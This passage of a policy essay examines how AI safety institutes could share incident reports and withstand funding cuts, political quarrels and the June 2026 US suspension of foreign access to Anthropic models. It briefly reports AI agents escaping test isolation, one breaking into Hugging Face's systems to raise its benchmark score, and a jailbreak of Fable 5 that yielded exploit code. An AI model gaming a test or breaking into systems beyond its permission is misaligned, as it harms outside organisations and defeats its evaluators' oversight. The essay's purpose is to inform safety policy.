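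Serious incidents are rarer, so pooling reports of them helps a lot. Suppose each of ten countries sees three serious incidents a year, and one incident in ten has the same hidden cause. It would take roughly two incidents with that cause to suspect a pattern. A country on its own has about a 3% chance of seeing at least two in a year, but if the countries pool all thirty incidents, the chance is about 82%. (For *n* incidents it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ − *n* × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹.) In practice the benefit would be less even, because most of the leading developers are American. The United States would supply most of the reports and would learn less from its partners than they would learn from it.

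More reports could overwhelm the agencies that receive them. If companies had reported a thousand escapes over three months, an agency would have received about 15 every working day. At two hours each, it would need four people just to read them. The American government could afford that, but a small office in Nairobi could not. Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that policymakers should tie cyber reporting to the public purposes it serves, and it would help to do the same for AI incidents. A warning lets others protect themselves, so it should be fast, short and rare. Reports for learning can be monthly summaries that count near-misses by type. Only an investigation needs the full record, and usually only one institute has to read it.

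The hardest objection to copying the cyber agencies is that AI incidents, unlike firewall flaws, have no common fix to distribute. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI could deactivate one model and rebuild its test environment, but neither step would protect other companies, because their agents and systems are different.

Other evaluators could still have acted on the news. METR estimated that 30–40% of the target programs in ExploitGym could not be broken in the way the test intended. Agents given an impossible task have more reason to look for a way around it, so anyone using the benchmark could have removed those tasks or watched them more closely. They could also have checked whether their own isolated agents could reach each other.

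These precautions reduce the opportunity for such behaviour but do not remove the tendency. Developers have no patch for a model that will break into another company's systems to get a better score. However, an institute that hears of such a case can recreate the situation safely and test which other models do the same.

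## What happens when a member withdraws, stops paying or is left out

An institute can warn its partners only while they still work with it and someone pays for what they share. Since early 2025, the cyber agencies have learned that cooperation or funding can stop quickly. The AI safety institutes had a similar experience in June 2026, when the United States cut off all foreigners' access to two advanced AI models in a single evening.

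### One payer

The US government pays for the CVE catalogue of software flaws. On 15 April 2025 MITRE, which runs the catalogue, warned its board that the contract would expire the next day. At the last moment, CISA used an option in the $57.8 million contract to extend it by 11 months, to March 2026, according to CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months*.

The catalogue never went offline. If it had, the old records would have stayed on the public code-sharing site GitHub, and companies holding blocks of unused numbers could have kept assigning them for a while. The security firm VulnCheck reserved 1,000 that week for this purpose. Once the blocks ran out, two researchers who found the same flaw would have had no neutral body to give it a single number.

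Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, later called the episode a "workflow issue" with contract paperwork and denied that the government had ever meant to stop paying, CPO Magazine reports. He may well be right, but that would mean late paperwork could have stopped a service used worldwide.

Some of CVE's board members had been preparing for a year to move the programme out of US government control, and on 16 April they announced a non-profit CVE Foundation. They described it as a step towards "eliminating a single point of failure", according to Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program* (2025).

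Europeans built catalogues of their own. ENISA opened the European Vulnerability Database in May 2025, and Luxembourg's response team started a system called GCVE, in which organisations assign numbers without a central authority. A 2022 directive already required the EU's database, so it was not simply a response to the scare. The database gives each flaw a European number and lists the CVE number beside it, so it still depends on CVE to some extent. ENISA also took on a larger role inside CVE in November 2025, when it became a "root", a body that recruits and supervises numbering authorities.

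CISA opposed handing the programme to a private body. According to a document quoted by The Record, private sponsors could have reasons to play down flaws that would hurt their business or reputation. The concern has some merit, since the most likely donors to a foundation sell software that appears in the catalogue. But a government that keeps some flaws secret for espionage also has a conflict of interest, which CISA's argument doesn't address.

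The funding now looks safer. Brumfield reports in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* that CISA and MITRE have renegotiated the contract to remove the expiry date, and that the programme seems to have become a protected line in CISA's budget. The board heard in January 2026 that the money would last well beyond March, according to daily.dev's summary of the article. The foundation is rethinking its role. Even board members know little about the terms of the contract, which one person close to the programme called "a mystery contract with a mystery number", according to a version of the article on longform.social.

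CISA's control has grown since then. In June, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a plan to write the agency's role in CVE into law through the annual defence bill. By August, officials were warning Congress against rules too rigid to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). Experts complained that CISA's September plan for better data did not settle how to identify affected software, and that the agency had not released the baseline figures needed to measure progress (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). In late 2026, CVE's budget is more secure but still comes from a single funder.

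### Fewer staff and less legal protection

Losing staff harms an agency more slowly than losing a contract does. CISA had about 3,300 employees at the start of 2025. The Department of Homeland Security's plan for that October's government shutdown listed 2,540, of whom 889 would keep working. During the shutdown, the department sent dismissal notices to much of the CISA division that handles relations with industry, states and foreign partners. The law that reopened the government in November required agencies to reverse such dismissals, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that an internal memo that month still put vacancies at about 40% in key areas. CISA planned to hire in 2026, but it is unclear how many of the posts it has filled.

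A foreign agency would probably notice the loss of a familiar contact. In *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in October 2026 that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who had helped oversee CISA's work on tracking software flaws, was leaving. Her departure may have nothing to do with the cuts, but her counterparts in Tokyo and The Hague now have to find a new contact, and neither legislation nor funding can quickly replace a working relationship built over nearly six years.

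Companies also lost some of their legal protection when Congress let the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapse on 30 September 2025. The act protects American companies from certain lawsuits when they share signs of an attack with each other or with the federal government, exempts what they share from freedom of information requests, and lets competitors exchange warnings without breaking antitrust law. Congress revived it in mid-November, let it lapse again for a few days at the end of January 2026, and then extended it to 30 September 2026. Because of these lapses, company lawyers now have to start by checking whether the act is in force.

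The act doesn't protect a company that sends its data directly to a foreign government, so a British or Japanese agency usually gets such data from CISA, which got it from an American company. If the company's lawyers stop it from sharing with CISA, the foreign agency never learns that the data exists. Industry groups predicted a sharp drop in sharing during the lapses, but nobody seems to have published figures on whether it happened.

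### Quarrels over intelligence

Some disputes were about how a partner might use the information. In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that they had become more careful about what they shared with the United States. In November CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence about suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean because it did not want to be complicit in American strikes that it considered illegal. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called the story false. The reported limit seems to have covered only that subject, and other sharing continued.

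The United States also restricted its own sharing. In March 2025 it stopped giving Ukraine intelligence for about a week to press Kyiv to negotiate with Russia, and resumed after talks in Saudi Arabia. That July, CBS News reported, the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, ordered her agencies not to share information about the peace negotiations with the other Five Eyes countries. Even American analysts who had worked with their allied counterparts for decades would have had to comply.

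The argument over Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone network equipment, went on for longer. In January 2020 Britain decided to let the company supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of British 5G networks. The American government thought China could use the equipment for spying or sabotage. In February an American ambassador said President Trump had told him to make clear that countries choosing untrustworthy suppliers would put intelligence sharing at risk.

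Despite the threat, Britain's NCSC and CISA published a joint advisory in April 2020 about criminals exploiting the pandemic, and another in May. Britain changed its policy on Huawei in July, after new American sanctions cut the company off from chip technology and the NCSC concluded that it could no longer manage the risk of using Huawei's equipment. Operators have until the end of 2027 to remove that equipment from their 5G networks. Ministers expected the decision to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. The two countries' technical staff kept working together throughout the dispute, but it ended because Britain, the smaller partner, gave way.

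### Reading the signatures

The published lists of participating agencies show no trend of agencies dropping out of joint advisories that accuse Russia or China. Such a trend might be expected if these quarrels had spread to the advisories.

| Advisory | Countries that signed | Some that did not |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024, Chinese hackers (Volt Typhoon) in critical infrastructure | 5 | All countries outside the Five Eyes |
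| May 2025, Russian military intelligence and logistics companies | 11 | New Zealand, Japan |
| August 2025, Chinese hackers in telephone networks | 13 | France, Denmark |
| April 2026, China-linked covert networks | 10 | France, Poland, Italy |

American and British agencies signed all four advisories. The May 2025 one came about three months after *The Guardian* reported that CISA staff had orders not to follow Russian threats, a claim the Department of Homeland Security denied. The number of countries willing to sign with the Americans has not collapsed, but four advisories are too few to prove that nothing changed, and the agencies may have shelved others without outsiders knowing.

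A partner can infer little from a single absence. New Zealand had blamed Russia for hacking several times before May 2025, so reluctance to offend Russia probably doesn't explain its absence from that month's advisory. France signed that advisory but neither of the later two on China, perhaps because of its policy on naming China or because it had no evidence to add. An agency may also be missing because the draft arrived late, a minister was travelling, the lawyers wanted another week or nobody asked it to sign. The only way to find out is to ask the agency, which may not answer. It is more worrying when an agency disappears from several documents on different subjects, particularly if its staff also stop attending meetings.

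### Eighteen days in June

The dispute over access to American AI models affects the institutes more directly, because they can't test a model they aren't allowed to use.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone |
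| 26 June | The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifted the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned to users worldwide |
| 1 September | Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only |
| 24 September | Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until US officials had checked them |
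| 12 October | The UK said that its institute would keep its early access |

The June order covered any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It reached the company at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too.

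Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Both claims come from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play the problem down. Still, the government lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, so the technical problem was apparently fixable in about two weeks.

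British testers had spent part of the previous weeks attacking the same safeguards at Anthropic's invitation. Their work didn't exempt Britain from the order, which made no exception for allied governments. The department that issued the order is also the parent of CAISI, the British institute's closest partner, but CAISI's staff evidently couldn't exempt their colleagues in London.

The effects lasted much longer than 18 days for some allies. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). ENISA could not test Mythos 5 until September, by which time American organisations already had its successor.

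The settlement also widened the gap between the American institute and the other institutes. Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, staff to work beside government testers, and a large amount of computing power. It said it hoped the arrangement could become a template for global coordination, but made no matching promise to any allied institute. In July, according to a CNBC report cited in TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the government also took control of the partner lists for the most powerful cyber models. A White House official replied that companies took part voluntarily.

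In September the White House gave a more open explanation. A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared new models with partners, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). This is a reasonable aim if the check takes a few days, since a model that can break into American networks is most dangerous before anyone has prepared for it. But British hospitals run much of the same software, and the delay would leave them unprepared for longer.

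Britain got the decision reversed after its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for access. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The British institute had never lost all access, as it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release at about the time Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

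### Do technical contacts survive a quarrel?

Technical work may continue through political disputes because the staff know each other and keep talking, or it may continue only as long as the largest member wants it to.

Decent evidence supports the more hopeful view. The British and American cyber agencies kept publishing together during the Huawei dispute. In July 2026, two weeks after the controls on Anthropic's models ended, CISA and its partners issued guidance on vulnerability disclosure (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*). The Dutch took part although their intelligence chiefs had become warier of Washington. Later that month, the British and American AI institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, and the Network finished its guidance on automated tests.

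None of that work went against American wishes, though, because Kimi K3 is Chinese and the guidance borrowed heavily from an American draft. When Washington objected, as with the peace talks in 2025 or early British access to new models in September 2026, good relations between technical staff did not prevent the restriction. A minister had to get the September decision reversed.

In February 2026 CAISI, the American institute, said in a NIST statement that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions. A month earlier President Trump had ordered the US to leave 66 international bodies, including the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build up their cyber defences. The Network was not on the list. The timing suggests that CAISI may have stressed American interests to show its own government that staying was worth the trouble, though allied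 institutes could take the statement as a warning that the US will block whatever doesn't suit it. If the US stays because the Network serves its interests, it may leave when officials decide that the Network no longer does.

Some in Washington may already see the institutes as a problem. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, thinks the US increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. According to The Next Web, a British-led group that depends on early access to American models could then look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride called any British strategy that relies on the institute for more than two years "unserious". The October reversal is only weak evidence against his view because it is so recent.

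The less hopeful view fits the evidence better for anything the US controls, such as unreleased American models, classified tests and the CVE budget. It fits less well elsewhere, since the other members ran the Network's third joint testing exercise without the Americans, and the European vulnerability database doesn't need American permission. If the US leaves, the remaining members can keep working on methods, translations and open-weight models, but they would have to rely on published material to study the American models their citizens use most.

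Staff contacts probably matter more for how quickly work restarts. After a three-month break, two testers who know each other's software can resume in a day, while strangers would need weeks to compare their set-ups.

### Safeguards, and what they would cost

If a member that pays a share *s* of a common budget leaves, the others must raise their payments by a fraction *s* / (1 − *s*) to keep the service going. If it paid 60%, the others must pay two and a half times as much as before. If it paid 25%, they must pay a third more, which most finance ministries could manage. The Network could therefore limit any one member to a quarter of the cost of a shared service.

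Suppose a common testing platform costs $3 million a year. The largest payer would contribute $750,000 and the other nine an average of $250,000. Even $250,000 is a serious sum for a small office, and some members would be paying for something they might otherwise get free from the Americans or the British. A reserve large enough to cover a year without the largest payer would take another $750,000. Members that pay will also want a vote on how to spend the money, so decisions will be slower than when one government runs the service.

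Evaluation software that is already public is easy to copy, but each copy will be useless within a year unless someone can run and repair it. A sensible minimum would be for two members outside the US and the UK to each rebuild the main tools from their own copy every six months and run a known test on them. That might take a few weeks of an engineer's time each year.

Secret test questions are harder to back up, because a second copy protects against a member leaving with the only set but also gives thieves another place to steal them from. The Network could split the questions so that three members each hold a different two-thirds. Any two members could then restore the full set, and no single leak would reveal everything, but no member could run the full test alone.

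A member that leaves will keep whatever it has learned. The other members should decide beforehand which test questions they would retire if one left, because a former partner might share those questions with developers in its own country.

The UK coordinates the Network, so a change of government or a budget cut there could leave the members without a coordinator. They could rotate the role every two years and name a deputy in another country, who would have the mailing lists and drafts and take over next. The Network would lose some experience at each handover. A small institute might also have to assign a tenth of its staff to administration, so members should be able to decline their turn.

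**Documents that don't need every member's name.** If each of ten members independently had a 95% chance of approving a draft by the deadline, all ten would approve it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and at least eight would approve it about 99% of the time. In reality the refusals would be related, since whatever bothers one government may bother its allies, but requiring only eight approvals would still be much faster.

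The lead would circulate the draft, set a deadline, and publish with the members that had agreed by then. The deadline would stop one government from blocking a warning by not responding. The document should say that a missing name does not imply disagreement, and members should be able to sign later. This approach would also reduce the pressure to find wording that everyone can accept, and a developer criticised in the document would point out which countries had not signed. If the US often did not sign, American companies would take the Network's warnings about American models much less seriously.

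**Access agreed between governments.** A University of Surrey paper on the June events recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts, and that they add the loss of frontier AI to their national risk registers. It describes the US order as a licence requirement. If future orders take that form, an allied institute could apply now for a standing licence naming its vetted staff and the computers they use, so that the company would know whom to leave connected.

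This looks worthwhile, because the application would take only a few weeks of lawyers' time and would have dealt with the practical problem that made Anthropic cut everyone off. But the US could attach conditions, such as seeing the results first, and would learn who tests American models abroad. It could also cancel the licence as suddenly as it imposed the June controls. Britain might get better terms if it offered something in return, such as tests that CAISI lacks the staff to run.

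A company that wants to sell in Europe cannot easily ignore the European Commission's legal power to test its models, whatever Washington prefers. But *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that developers are reluctant to give the European AI Office access because it is a regulator. An institute with legal powers may get the model but have fewer candid conversations with the engineers who built it. The power also covers only models offered in the European market, so it would have done little about Mythos 5.1 while Anthropic was keeping that model for American organisations.

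The June order followed a single report of a weakness that Anthropic considered minor, and governments had no agreed way to rate how serious it was. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale for jailbreaks with four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily other people could find it. If CAISI and the British institute had both scored the Amazon technique as minor on 12 June, it would have been harder to justify cutting off every foreigner. The institutes should test any such scale themselves before adopting it, since the companies writing it would gain from low scores. To do this, several teams would separately score the same few dozen jailbreaks, which would take each team perhaps a month.

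Small institutes can't do all of this. An office of ten people would do best to start with the standing licence and a rule for publishing without every member, because both take mostly legal and diplomatic work. It should also be good at testing open-weight models, because their hacking abilities are not far behind those of closed models and no foreign government can cut off an institute's access once it has downloaded the weights.
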